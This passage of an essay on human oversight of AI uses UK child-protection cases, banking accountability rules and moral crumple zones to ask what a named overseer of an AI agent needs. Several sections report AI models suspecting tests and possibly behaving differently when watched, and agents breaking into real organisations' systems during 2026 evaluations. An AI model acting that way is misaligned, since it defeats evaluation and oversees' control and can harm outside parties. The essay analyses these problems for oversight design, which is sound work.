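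An organisation can copy some of these conditions, for example by having the overseer reach her own view before she sees the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They found that people then accepted fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions than people who were only given explanations with the suggestions, but participants liked the most effective designs least. The benefits officer could work out the income on ten payslips each morning before looking at the agent's figures. She would find this tedious, but she would catch the payslip error on the first day.

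The fifth premise therefore looks weak if the overseer knows only what the system shows her, but fairly plausible if she has her own source of facts and time to use it.

### AI notes in social work

Many social workers in Britain now use AI tools that record and transcribe conversations, then draft a summary or an assessment, which the social worker is supposed to check before it goes on file. This closely matches the role of a named overseer, since the professional whose name is on the record answers for what the AI wrote. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the Christian campaign group CARE, 85 local authorities use such tools in social care.

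The figure comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025 for a report published in February 2026, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises people on social care law. Almost all the social workers described benefits, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*. Less typing can let social workers pay more attention to the person in the room, as reviewers repeatedly ask them to do.

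The tools also generate false information. CARE mentions official records containing false warnings that someone was having suicidal thoughts. A mistake like that could lead to an unnecessary crisis visit or count against a parent in court years later. The study's interviews can show that such errors happen, but not how often.

A social worker who has just been in the conversation ought to catch an invented remark about suicide in the summary because, like the hotline staff, she has heard something for herself. She is less likely to notice an omission, such as a child's hesitation before answering, because a tidy summary gives her no reason to look for it. Her advantage also fades, since by Friday she may remember Monday's visit mainly through the summary. The manager who approves the assessment was not at the visit.

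Social workers agree that they are responsible for the output of AI tools, but disagree about what that requires. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the finding that they assume full responsibility but vary significantly in their views of the tools' reliability and of the "human in the loop". Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* adds that they are accountable despite a lack of training and guidance. One social worker may compare an AI summary with its transcript line by line while another may skim it for spelling mistakes, and both can honestly say they checked it.

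Checking a transcript thoroughly is slow. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so an hour's visit produces about 9,000 words, which take nearly 40 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The transcript may also be wrong, and then only the recording can show what someone said. If the tool saves an hour of typing, a full check uses up most of that time.

Government Technology reports that councils' evaluations have concentrated on efficiency more than on the people receiving care. An evaluation of that kind would count a two-minute check as a success. Councils would learn more by comparing 50 finished records with the recordings, then counting the errors that remained and the minutes each social worker had spent looking for them. Until they do this, they won't know how many errors get past the named professional who approves each record.

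A sensible compromise would be for the social worker to properly check anything about suicide, violence or injuries every time, along with everything the summary attributes to the child. She could also dictate her own three main points in the car, before she sees the AI's version.

### AI models that suspect a test

Besides systems that make mistakes, an overseer might face one that behaves well only when it suspects someone is testing it, as a parent might behave well only during a home visit.

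Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a document on the model's abilities and risks, that the model's output sometimes expressed suspicion that it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has seen similar output from newer models.

The testers face the same problem as the social worker. They want to know how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being watched, but they can only see how it behaves when it may think it is. A good result is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the model suspected nothing.

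The comparison with disguised compliance fails on the question of intent. A parent who dresses a child in long sleeves to cover bruises is deliberately hiding them. A model that writes "this may be a test" may be right, since tests often contain clues such as fictional companies and oddly convenient passwords. It may then act as it would have anyway. To establish deception, researchers would have to show that the suspicion changed the model's behaviour and that the change served to conceal something.

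A model that suspects it is being tested can even behave worse as a result. When Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026, some of them discounted the evidence that these were real. A parent who thinks a social worker is watching has every reason to behave well, but a model may have no reason to hold back if it treats its surroundings as simulated.

Researchers can compare how a model behaves when it suspects a test with how it behaves when it doesn't, but this gets harder as suspicion becomes common. Suppose a model suspects a test in 950 of 1,000 cases. If it has a 2% chance of misbehaving in each of the other 50, there is about a 36% chance that the testers see no misbehaviour in them (0.98⁵⁰). A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it.

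More realistic tests help, and so does checking the system's ordinary work, which is the nearest thing to an unannounced visit. The benefits officer has an easier task than the testers because she can take last week's real claims, work out some of the incomes herself, and compare her answers with the agent's. A misread payslip will show up whether or not the agent acted as if it was being checked.

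## Authority and blame

Once the benefits officer concludes that the housing benefit agent is misreading payslips, she still has to stop it. The argument's sixth premise is that she can act on her judgement. She therefore needs authority, meaning the power to stop the system, change it or escalate the problem without needing permission from anyone who gains if it keeps running.

Authority is easily confused with responsibility, which is the duty to act, and with blame, which follows a failure. If an overseer's job description tells her to prevent wrong refusals but only the finance director can pause the AI agent, she has responsibility without authority. The director also has a reason not to pause the agent, because it saves him money. When a newspaper finds out about the refusals, the overseer may get the blame because the register names her. The EU AI Act will require deployers to give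 overseers authority, but it does not define the word.

A person can have authority without deciding alone. An English social worker cannot remove a child from home on her own judgement. The council must first persuade a court, which has no stake in the outcome. In an emergency, a police officer can keep a child somewhere safe for up to 72 hours without a court order. One person can therefore act quickly for a short time, but anything longer needs the agreement of somebody neutral.

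### Victoria Climbié's social worker

Victoria Climbié was eight when she died in London in February 2000, with 128 injuries. Her great-aunt, Marie-Therese Kouao, and Kouao's boyfriend, Carl Manning, had abused her for months, and a jury convicted both of murder. Victoria had lived in England for less than a year, and in that time she had come to the attention of four social services departments, two police child protection teams and two hospitals.

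Victoria Climbié had an allocated social worker, Lisa Arthurworrey, in the London borough of Haringey for 211 days. *The Victoria Climbié Inquiry* (Laming, 2003) found that Arthurworrey saw her only four times, never for more than half an hour, and said little more to her than hello. Haringey formally closed the case on the day Victoria died.

Arthurworrey had been a qualified social worker for 19 months and had never completed a section 47 enquiry or handled the case of a child in hospital. She had 19 cases that August, though the office's own rules set a maximum of 12. Ten of the 19 were child protection cases, according to Community Care's *Key social worker in Climbie case complained of ‘poor supervision’*. She found Victoria's file on her desk one morning, and her manager, who had apparently not read it, told her it was about a child in hospital with scabies. An earlier meeting had produced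 a sensible list of 18 tasks, with no deadlines and no clear record of who should do them.

She waited about seven weeks for her first formal supervision on the case. It lasted around five minutes, and the manager's note is eight handwritten lines long. Over seven months, her supervisors spent no more than half an hour in total discussing Victoria with her. They made several of the most important decisions in what staff called "corridor conversations".

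Arthurworrey did have authority over the most important decision, which was whether Victoria could leave hospital. In early August 1999 Victoria was safe there with scalds to her head, and staff expected social services to look into her home before she returned. Arthurworrey and a police officer had planned to visit the flat, but the officer refused to go after hearing that scabies was infectious. They interviewed Victoria briefly in hospital and approved her discharge. Laming lists ten steps that should have been taken before the discharge, including visiting the flat and talking to the doctor who had referred her.

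Arthurworrey had power over the discharge but didn't see the danger, so the case is a poor example of someone who saw it and could not act. Her power was of little use without the experience, time and supervision to use it well, and she seems to have had much less power over her own workload. Laming recommended that managers check a social worker's training, experience and available time before giving her a case. He also wanted councils to call a case "allocated" only if the social worker was actively working with the child, because otherwise the label was "meaningless".

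Both recommendations would suit AI systems. The benefits officer may need the authority to refuse a second agent, or to hand back the first, before she needs a stop button. If a council gives her three more systems to watch, it may still list her as the overseer of all four, but she will have stopped overseeing some of them.

### Where Laming placed the responsibility

Laming thought the front-line staff's work was generally very poor, and said that people who fail at a basic part of their job must take responsibility for it. But he directed most of his criticism at managers and senior members of the organisations, whose job was to ensure that services had enough money, staff and support.

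Several of these people told Laming that they had not known how bad things were. A councillor said that whenever she asked, the director of social services told her everything was fine. Haringey's former chief executive said that, apart from resources, he could not think what else he could have done. Laming replied that it was their job to know, and that ignorance was not a legitimate defence.

In July 1999, three weeks before Arthurworrey received the case, senior practitioners and team managers in her office wrote a memorandum to warn their leaders that a reorganisation was damaging morale. They added that an inquiry into an earlier child's death had warned against reorganising in the summer. A union representative said he never received a reply. Still, the leaders had some reason to feel reassured, because a government-backed review that year reported no concerns about child protection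 practice in Haringey.

After Victoria's death, Haringey suspended several junior staff, who faced disciplinary action, while some of the most senior officers moved to other jobs that Laming presumed were better paid. The Independent reported that Victoria's father was glad some of those involved had lost their jobs, but he asked, "How about the people at the top?" and said that sacking the lower ranks would not make the problems disappear.

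Laming called for a clear line of accountability from top to bottom, with no doubt about who was responsible at each level. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A management solution to keeping children safe* argues that the evidence did not support his analysis, and that extra supervision and reorganisation were likely to be ineffective or even harmful. But the government largely agreed with him, and the Children Act 2004 required every council responsible for children's services to appoint a director of children's services, making one person answerable for both schools and child protection.

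### Peter Connelly and the accountable director

Haringey's first director under the new law was Sharon Shoesmith, a former teacher and schools inspector. She had no background in social work, a predictable result of combining two professions in one post, so she left the daily management of child protection to a deputy with a social work background.

Peter Connelly, whom newspapers called Baby P, died in Haringey in August 2007, aged 17 months. He was on a child protection plan at the time. In November 2008 his mother, her boyfriend and the boyfriend's brother stood convicted of causing or allowing his death. The next day the minister responsible, Ed Balls, asked inspectors for an urgent report on the borough. They completed their review in less than three weeks, although such reviews normally took five months.

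The inspectors severely criticised social care, health and the police but, as was their usual practice, named nobody in their report. They criticised Shoesmith personally only when they met Balls on the morning of 1 December. That afternoon he announced at a press conference that he was removing her, and she learned of it from the television news. Haringey dismissed her a week later, without notice or compensation.

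In May 2011 the Court of Appeal ruled that Balls and Haringey had both acted unlawfully because neither had treated Shoesmith fairly. The full judgment appears in Employment Cases Update's *Shoesmith v Ofsted & Others [2011] EWCA Civ 642* (2011). The government's lawyers had argued that the new post existed to make one person responsible, so it did not matter whether she was personally to blame, and she could not defend herself by saying she had delegated. Lord Justice Maurice Kay disagreed, writing that accountability "is not synonymous with 'Heads must roll'." He thought an accountable person must explain what went wrong, must have a proper chance to do so, and faces consequences if the explanation is not good enough.

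The judges took no view on whether Shoesmith was to blame or should have kept her job. They also dismissed her claim against the inspectors. The Supreme Court refused to hear appeals from the government and Haringey, as Personnel Today's *Supreme Court rejects appeal against Sharon Shoesmith ruling* reports. Shoesmith later agreed a six-figure settlement.

Shoesmith had wide authority over her own department, but the inspectors also found fault with police and health services that she could not command. They criticised her for chairing the local safeguarding board, saying its chair should be independent, although government guidance at the time recommended that the director chair it. Her post made it easy to see whom to remove, but the inspectors' findings covered a much larger group of people. Although Haringey had one accountable director, the inspectors found that its managers had still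 not done everything Laming had asked for, such as giving written feedback to people who made referrals.

### Blame and defensive practice

Eileen Munro began her review of child protection while Shoesmith's case was still going through the courts. She thought well-meant reforms had failed partly because of how people reacted when a child died.

When staff expect the public to blame them for a death, they look for decisions that will be easy to defend, which is usually called defensive practice. Munro writes in the first report of *The Munro Review of Child Protection* that following the rules can seem less risky to some professionals than taking personal responsibility for a judgement. A social worker who completes an assessment on time has protected herself, whether or not she has learned anything about the child. UK Human Rights Blog (2011) lists Munro's other explanations for defensive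 practice, including too much weight on performance indicators and a belief that child protection could be free of uncertainty.

Inquiries can make this worse. The final report of the UK Government's *Munro Review* notes that 70% to 80% of inquiries in various fields have named human error as a significant cause. Hindsight makes the danger look more obvious than it was, so reviewers conclude that somebody should have seen it. Managers then put more pressure on staff, write more rules and check compliance more closely, which leaves staff less time for families.

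Munro also thought that fear of missing a case was producing too many referrals. Provisional figures showed an 11% rise, from 547,000 in 2008–09 to 607,000 in 2009–10, the first full year after the Connelly trial. But in each year, about 6% of the referred children were on protection plans. If none of the extra 60,000 referrals had led to a plan, the share would have fallen to about 5.4%, so some of them may have concerned children in real danger. Nervous staff may also have become quicker to put children on plans, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the increase was defensive.

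Munro called clear lines of accountability vitally important and did not conclude that councils should stop naming people. She recommended that directors of children's services should not normally take on unrelated duties that would distract them. She objected to ending an inquiry as soon as it had found a person who made a mistake, and wanted reviewers to go on to ask why the mistake had seemed reasonable at the time.

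A frightened overseer of an AI system could become defensive in two opposite ways, neither of which helps claimants much. If her managers complain mainly about delays, she will let doubtful decisions through and keep a record showing that she followed the procedure. If she expects to lose her job over a single wrong refusal, she may pause the agent every time she feels uneasy.

### The moral crumple zone

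*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human in an automated system can protect the technology much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by collapsing in a crash. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if she had little control over it, and the system's reputation is preserved.

Her main historical example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, in which more than a third of a reactor's core melted. Maintenance work had accidentally cut off some of the cooling water, and a relief valve then stuck open. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off pumps that were cooling the core. Two weeks later a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no instrument that directly showed the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had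 to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about a fault in the pipes and chosen not to shut the plant down.

These operators could override the automatic safety system, and doing so made the accident worse. The power to intervene is dangerous when the person who has it can't tell what is happening. A benefits officer who misreads a chart could likewise stop an agent that was working correctly and leave people waiting for their rent money.

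Elish opens with a harder case, in which a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she crossed a road in Arizona with her bicycle. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. US accident investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking and reduced the crew from two people to one.

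But the driver had also been looking at her phone, and she had a working brake pedal. The investigators thought she would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. Blaming her was therefore partly fair, and the idea of a moral crumple zone explains only why she alone faced a criminal charge. It would fit her case fully only if she could not have prevented the death with the information, time and controls she had.

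### The case for personal consequences

Blame does a lot of damage, but promising an overseer that nothing will happen to her whatever she does would probably weaken her oversight. English GPs faced no obvious penalty if their named patients never saw them, and having a named GP made no measurable difference. Experiments on shared monitoring and automation bias likewise suggest that people check more carefully when they expect somebody to examine their own work. Haringey's leaders, who told Laming that nobody had informed them, were working under an arrangement in which it was safer not to ask.

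Bankers had used similar defences after the 2008 financial crisis. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained that senior bankers avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in banks in 2016 and covered most of the financial industry by the end of 2019.

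Regulators must approve each senior manager before she starts. Her firm writes a statement of her responsibilities, and larger firms also map how all the statements fit together, which should expose any gaps. If the firm breaks a rule, a regulator can act against her under this duty only if it shows that she was responsible for that part of the business and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach. An earlier version of the law would have required her to prove that she had taken such steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016, before it took effect.

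The people in these posts typically control the staff and budget of the area they answer for, unlike most lead professionals in England's budget-holding pilots. The standard also allows a senior manager to argue in her defence that she delegated the work, provided she chose someone competent and kept checking on it. The government would have denied Shoesmith that defence.

### Does the regime work?

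The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators involved, published an *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* in 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime was having a positive effect on behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and a change in managers' behaviour does not necessarily mean that fewer customers lose money.

Penalties have been rare, but one case resembles the problem of overseeing AI. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform run by an outside supplier from the same banking group. Many of its 5.2 million customers then had trouble using their accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca,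 £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised the supplier properly, including getting enough evidence that the supplier was ready.

TSB was fined nearly 600 times as much as the executive, so naming him did not spare his employer. A council that buys an AI agent is in a similar position to TSB, and "the provider said it was ready" would be an equally weak excuse. But the case covers only what happened after a failure, so we can't learn from it how many executives delayed a risky project for fear of a fine.

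The regime also produces some defensive practice. Lawyers advise senior managers to keep detailed records of the steps they take, and an executive busy documenting a decision may have less time to think about it. In July 2025 the government and the regulators proposed simplifying the regime after complaints about paperwork and slow approvals.

It already applies to AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the other regulator, explained in its *AI Update* (2024) that senior managers answer for AI used in their part of the business as they do for everything else there. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 84% of responding firms had somebody accountable for their approach to AI, but 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury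 Committee asked the FCA for guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects senior managers to have about AI that might cause harm.

The regime is a good argument for personal consequences when the person has real power and a fair defence. It is a weaker guide to the benefits officer's job. Senior bankers are well paid for the risk and can hire lawyers. Schools and health services in England's pathfinder areas were reluctant to take on the lead's role, partly because they feared carrying the risk. The finance director is the council's closer equivalent to a senior banker. It would be fairer to make him show that he gave the officer enough time, information and power than to fine her for what she missed.

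### Who can stop an AI system

At least three people could stop the housing benefit agent from refusing a claim. A benefits officer handling an individual case could reverse the decision, which takes a few minutes but leaves the fault in place. The overseer could pause the agent for the whole council, but her colleagues would then have to process claims by hand. The provider could withdraw the faulty update from all 50 councils that use it, but that might bring back an older bug. Interventions that protect more people are also more disruptive, and more people would prefer to delay them.

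Stopping an agent also requires that the agent not resist. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027, so the code is evidence only of how the company wants its models to behave.

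The following month, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or be compromised (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). He said an authorised person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task.

That is a sensible minimum, but it leaves the organisation to decide who is authorised and what happens to her afterwards. The council may have authorised only the finance director, who could be on a plane when the agent needs to be stopped. Or the officer may be authorised but afraid to act, because an agent stopped halfway through a batch may have written to some claimants without recording its decisions. The council could test for these problems by pausing the agent for an hour every few months, when nothing is wrong. It would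 learn whether the stop button worked, who objected, and how long staff needed to put things right.

When nobody stops an AI system in time, legal action may target the company rather than the individual overseer. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

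California is suing the company that chose the safeguards, which makes it harder to put the blame on one employee. Such lawsuits may also give companies a reason to pay for better oversight before something goes wrong. But a company that loses in court can still look for an employee to dismiss, and a large enough company may treat the damages as a cost of doing business. The TSB case suggests that the law can pursue both the organisation and a senior individual, as long as it holds each responsible only for what they could have done.

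### A pause that breaches a contract

The council might also run its agent for three smaller councils nearby, under a contract that promises them decisions every working day. Each day's pause would then breach the contract and cost the council £5,000. The benefits officer's job description says she may pause the agent whenever she suspects a fault, but the penalty may mean she lacks the authority to do so in practice.

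The cost of a pause doesn't by itself remove the officer's authority to order one. A surgeon who cancels an unsafe operation costs her hospital thousands of pounds, but she still has the authority to cancel it. The contract does, however, change which decisions the officer's employer considers good. Suppose a real fault would cause 40 wrong refusals a day, each costing the council £150 to put right. A day's pause would save the council £6,000 if there is a fault and nothing if there isn't. Since the pause costs £5,000, the expected saving covers it only if the officer is at least 83% sure there is a fault (5,000 ÷ 6,000).

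If each wrong refusal also costs the claimant £500 in rent arrears and bank charges, a justified pause prevents £26,000 of harm and expense, so she should pause once she is about 19% sure (5,000 ÷ 26,000). The numbers are invented, and the threshold should be somewhat higher because a pause also delays people with valid claims. But when her confidence falls between the two thresholds, she can do the right thing for claimants by pausing and still appear to have wasted the council's money.

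Under this contract the overseer has authority on paper to pause the agent, but whether she has it in practice depends on how the council treats a pause that turns out to have been unnecessary. She will probably find out after her first false alarm. If the finance director asks her to check with him next time, she will need permission from someone who gains when the agent keeps running, and she will no longer have the authority described in her job description. Even if he doesn't ask, a line about contract breaches in her annual appraisal would have much the same effect.

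The council could protect the officer by renegotiating the contract so that she can pause the agent for up to 72 hours without a penalty, just as the police can protect a child for that long without going to court. Somebody outside the benefits and finance departments would decide whether the pause should continue. That person should judge the officer's decision by what she knew at the time, as the reasonable steps standard tries to do for bankers. The smaller councils would want something in return, perhaps a yearly cap on pauses or a promise of staff to process urgent claims by hand.

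If the other councils refuse, the penalties should at least come out of the finance director's budget and stay out of the overseer's appraisal. Recording every pause and what happened to the person who ordered it would also help, because an overseer who has not paused the agent in two years may have had no reason to, or may have been deterred by what happened to the last person who tried.

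## How far lessons about families apply to AI systems

The argument's seventh premise is that overseeing an AI system is enough like protecting a child for the same lessons to apply. A lesson about families might not apply to AI systems because software is different, or because it was never properly established for families. Many of the lessons come from serious case reviews, which show how something went wrong much better than they show how often it happens or what would have prevented it.

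### What the reviews leave out

Reviewers study cases that ended badly. They examined 235 in the two and a half years to September 2019, or about 94 a year. Councils received 650,900 referrals in 2018–19, roughly 7,000 for every review.

Suppose reviewers read 100 cases in which a child came to serious harm, and find that responsibility was unclear in 60 of them. To tell whether unclear responsibility is dangerous, they would also need to know how common it was in the cases nobody reviewed. In the table below, the 100 cases come from 10,000 similar ones, and each row assumes a different rate of unclear responsibility among all 10,000.

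| Cases with unclear responsibility | Serious harm where responsibility was unclear | Serious harm where it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 60 of 2,000 (3%) | 40 of 8,000 (0.5%) |
| 6,000 | 60 of 6,000 (1%) | 40 of 4,000 (1%) |
| 8,000 | 60 of 8,000 (0.75%) | 40 of 2,000 (2%) |

Imagined figures show why reviewing only cases that ended in harm is not enough. In this example, 100 of 10,000 children came to harm, and reviewers read only those 100 files and found unclear responsibility in 60. If responsibility was unclear in 2,000 of the 10,000 cases, children in those cases were six times as likely to come to harm as the others. If it was unclear in 6,000, they were equally likely to come to harm, and if it was unclear in 8,000, they were less likely to. The reviewers could not tell which was true from the 100 files. Even a sixfold difference would not prove that unclear responsibility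 causes harm. Families with many problems tend to have many agencies involved, so the same problems could endanger the child and make it unclear who was responsible.

Serious case reviewers rarely have a comparison group, but researchers sometimes do. *Association of Child Maltreatment With Risk of Death During Childhood*, a study from South Australia, compared 1,635 children who died before they were 16 with 8,175 who did not. Of those who died, 83% had mothers who were 21 or over at the birth, compared with 91% of the other children. Someone who saw only the first figure might think that having a very young mother hardly mattered. The study did not examine how agencies had handled the children's cases.

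What reviewers record also depends on what they are looking for. They mentioned poverty in 35% of cases from 2014–17 and 49% of cases from 2017–19, but Dickens and colleagues cannot tell whether the families had become poorer or reviewers had become more willing to mention it. Reviewers who expect to find that nobody was responsible for the risk may likewise find it more often.

### Judging a decision by how it ended

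Munro (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty in child protection*, separates two kinds of mistake. In the first, a social worker does something she could have known was wrong, such as skipping a necessary check. In the second, she makes the best choice she can with the facts she has, but the less likely outcome happens.

Suppose a council correctly judges that 200 children each have a 0.5% chance of serious harm at home and would probably be worse off in care, so it leaves them at home. On average, one of them will be seriously harmed. A reviewer will find warnings in that child's file, but the other 199 files may contain similar warnings. In an earlier study, Munro found that a quarter of child death reviews concluded that the danger was unpredictable.

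Hindsight can also make a weak explanation sound convincing. Laming wrote that Victoria Climbié's social workers could have greatly improved her chances by doing "the simple things properly". An article from BASW, the UK's professional association for social workers, calls this virtually a tautology, because it amounts to saying they failed by not doing what they should have done.

Munro gives a more useful account of one simple error. Victoria's social worker did not read past the first page of a medical report, and so missed comments about suspected abuse. The report had come through the office fax machine, which had needed servicing for some time and produced smudged pages. The social worker should still have read it. But if a manager had only disciplined her, the fax machine would still have produced smudged reports.

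### Do other sources find the same faults?

Defenders of the reviews can reply that inspectors and researchers find the same faults, which is a good answer to the worry that reviewers have described a few very unusual cases. Dickens and colleagues mention poor assessments and poor exchange of information, and point to joint inspections of how agencies deal with neglect, domestic abuse and sexual exploitation.

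It does not show that the faults cause the deaths, and it may weaken that claim. The more common a fault is among children who come to no serious harm, the less it can explain why others do. If responsibility is unclear in most cases, the truth may be closer to the second or third row of the table than to the first.

Reviews are more convincing when they trace how one event led to another. For example, staff went to the wrong house because they had Sara Sharif's old address, and establishing that doesn't require a comparison group. The experiments on shared monitoring add the comparison that reviews lack, because researchers tested people with and without a partner. Together, the reviews and experiments are reasonable evidence that unclear responsibility contributes to some deaths, but they do not show how many.

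### Do reviews make children safer?

If agencies learned to prevent deaths by reading reviews, the number of deaths ought to fall. Whether it did depends on the starting year. Reviews of deaths directly caused by maltreatment stayed near 28 a year up to 2014–17, but *Pathways to harm, pathways to protection* (Sidebotham, Brandon and colleagues, 2016) gives an average of 34 a year for 2005–14, with a range from 22 to 42, and 26 to 28 in each of the last three years of that period.

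The numbers are also too small to reveal a modest improvement. With about 28 deaths a year, chance would typically move the figure by about five. A three-year total would have to be more than a quarter below that of the previous three years for anyone to be reasonably confident that the fall was real. Agencies might have saved several children a year without these figures showing it.

*What do Serious Case Reviews achieve?* (Sidebotham, 2012) cites two studies of death records which found that violent deaths of children in England and Wales had fallen since the 1970s. Sidebotham thinks reviews have influenced policy and practice, but calls it "a huge extrapolation" to credit them with any fall in maltreatment. Most maltreated children are unknown to child protection services, and many other things changed over the same period.

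Agencies may be learning even when reviews keep repeating the same lessons. Once agencies learn a lesson, there are fewer cases in which they ignored it, so reviewers mostly see the lessons that haven't been learned. Sidebotham gives the example of Maria Colwell, a seven-year-old whose death in 1973 led to a public inquiry. A main difficulty in her case was getting a doctor to examine her. Professionals now accept that a child with suspected physical abuse needs a medical examination, though they don't always arrange one, as Arthur Labinjo-Hughes's case showed. Lessons also recur because new staff have to learn what their predecessors knew.

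Even *What is really wrong with serious case reviews?*, an article that disputes the Wood review's criticisms, accepts that findings and recommendations had become repetitive. Reviewers did shorten their lists, from an average of 47 recommendations per review in 2009–11 to seven in the next two overviews and ten in the last. A shorter list is easier for a council to carry out, but the drop does not show that councils acted on the recommendations.

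Research in Practice's *Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel Learning Support and Capability Project* (2025), a study for the national Panel, called for a different approach. The people it spoke to, who commission, write and take part in reviews, nearly always described learning as more training, updated tools or new policies. A health professional objected that "it's not about knowledge" and pointed to culture, leadership and resources. One reviewer had recommended that a local partnership find a way to make staff more confident about something, but the partnership wanted the recommendation changed to writing a policy. The reviewer refused, because a policy might help but would not solve the problem.

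The researchers want reviewers to ask why staff acted as they did, and want national government to respond when the causes are outside local control. They found little evidence about what agencies do in response to recommendations or whether children benefit. Their study was small and based mostly on interviews and group discussions, so it is better evidence of what frustrates professionals than of how well reviews work.

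Reviews also take a long time. *Annual review of local child safeguarding practice reviews* (Dickens, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) found that only five of 75 reviews completed in 2021 met the 26-week deadline. The median was 58 weeks, and an AI provider might update its system several times in that period.

An organisation that uses AI can therefore learn from the reviews how oversight fails, but it should be more sceptical of the remedies in them, including naming an overseer, which needs separate evidence.

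### How an AI system differs from a family

A social worker who spends an hour with a family every two weeks sees about 0.3% of the family's life, usually by appointment. A council can log everything its housing benefit AI agent does. Unrecorded facts should therefore be a much smaller problem, but unread ones may be a larger one, as happened with Anthropic's transcripts of the break-ins. The log covers only what the agent did, so it would include a refused claim but not the claimant's eviction two months later.

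The council can also run experiments that it could not run in child protection, where no council could leave a random half of its endangered children without a social worker. It could send a random half of the agent's decisions to one named officer and the other half to a pool of colleagues, plant the same errors in both, and count how many each caught. A few councils that did this for a year could learn more about named overseers of AI than they will from reviews of children's deaths. Testing the agent itself is a little harder, because some AI models behave differently when their inputs look like a test.

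Investigators of an AI failure can also guard against hindsight. They could take the log from the day before the failure, mix it with logs from 20 days that weren't followed by a failure, and ask an experienced officer which one worries her. If she can't pick it out, they should hesitate to blame the overseer for missing it.

Stopping an agent usually does much less harm than removing a child. Munro points out that a social worker may have no harmless option, because foster care can protect a child from abuse but damage her important relationships or leave her without a settled home. The courts require evidence that a child has suffered significant harm or is likely to, and can make an order only if it is necessary. Social workers therefore rightly leave some children in homes where there is a risk. An overseer can pause an agent on much weaker evidence, because the main harm is delay. That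 would not be true of a system people cannot safely do without, such as one that sorts emergency calls.

The causes of harm also differ. Sidebotham and colleagues warn that methods for investigating plane crashes need adapting for child abuse cases. A crash may result from faults in the airline's own systems, whereas the person who hurts a child is outside the agencies' systems. The payslip error is more like the plane crash, because the provider can correct how the agent reads payslips and test the correction on thousands of old claims. Social workers can't correct a violent father in this way. Families are a closer comparison when somebody sends the agent forged payslips, or when an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for, as in the 2026 break-ins.

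Copies of an AI system can fail together in a way that families rarely do, because 50 councils can all receive the same faulty update. Suppose each council's copy of the agent has a 2% chance of developing a serious fault in any week. If the faults were independent, about one council would have a new problem in an average week, and the others could lend it staff. If all the copies shared the same faults, no council would have a new problem in about 49 weeks out of 50, but in the remaining week they would all need help at once. Shared faults are easier to learn from, though. An engineer who explains why the agent misread one payslip may have explained thousands of other misreadings, whereas finding out why one father lied tells a reviewer little about why another did.

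When a provider updates an AI agent, the last assessment may no longer be useful, even though the name on the file is the same. The same can happen when a mother's new boyfriend moves into a child's home. However, the mother may have reasons to hide him, while the provider knows exactly when it changed the agent.

Finally, families have a right to privacy, which limits how closely anyone can watch them. An AI agent has no such right, but the claimants do, and a complete log of the agent's work contains many details of their lives. The council could show the overseer each payslip and calculation without the claimant's name, and let her see the rest of the file only when she finds something wrong.

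### One overseer with two jobs

Suppose a conscientious woman visits one family for an hour every two weeks. She is then assigned to oversee an AI agent that takes 5,000 actions a day, and she keeps the same schedule of an hour every other Monday.

The agent takes 70,000 actions between sessions. If a new fault spoils 1% of them, 700 go wrong. In a one-hour session, the overseer can examine 60 actions at a minute each. If she chooses them at random, she has about a 45% chance of seeing at least one faulty action (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). If she sees none, another 700 go wrong before her next session.

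Two weeks can also be too long to leave a child in danger. But a bruise or a change in the child's mood may still be noticeable at the next visit, whereas an overseer who read 60 correct decisions would have no hint of the 700 wrong ones. Her advantage with the agent is that she can look at any action without an appointment. If she read 60 random actions every day, she would have about an 84% chance of finding the fault within three days, by which time around 150 actions would have gone wrong.

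That would take 14 hours a fortnight instead of one, and it would work only for common faults. She would almost certainly miss a single disastrous action among the 70,000. To prevent such actions, she needs software that checks every action and can block the dangerous ones before they happen. She would then make some of her most important decisions before anything had gone wrong, when she helped to decide what the software should block.

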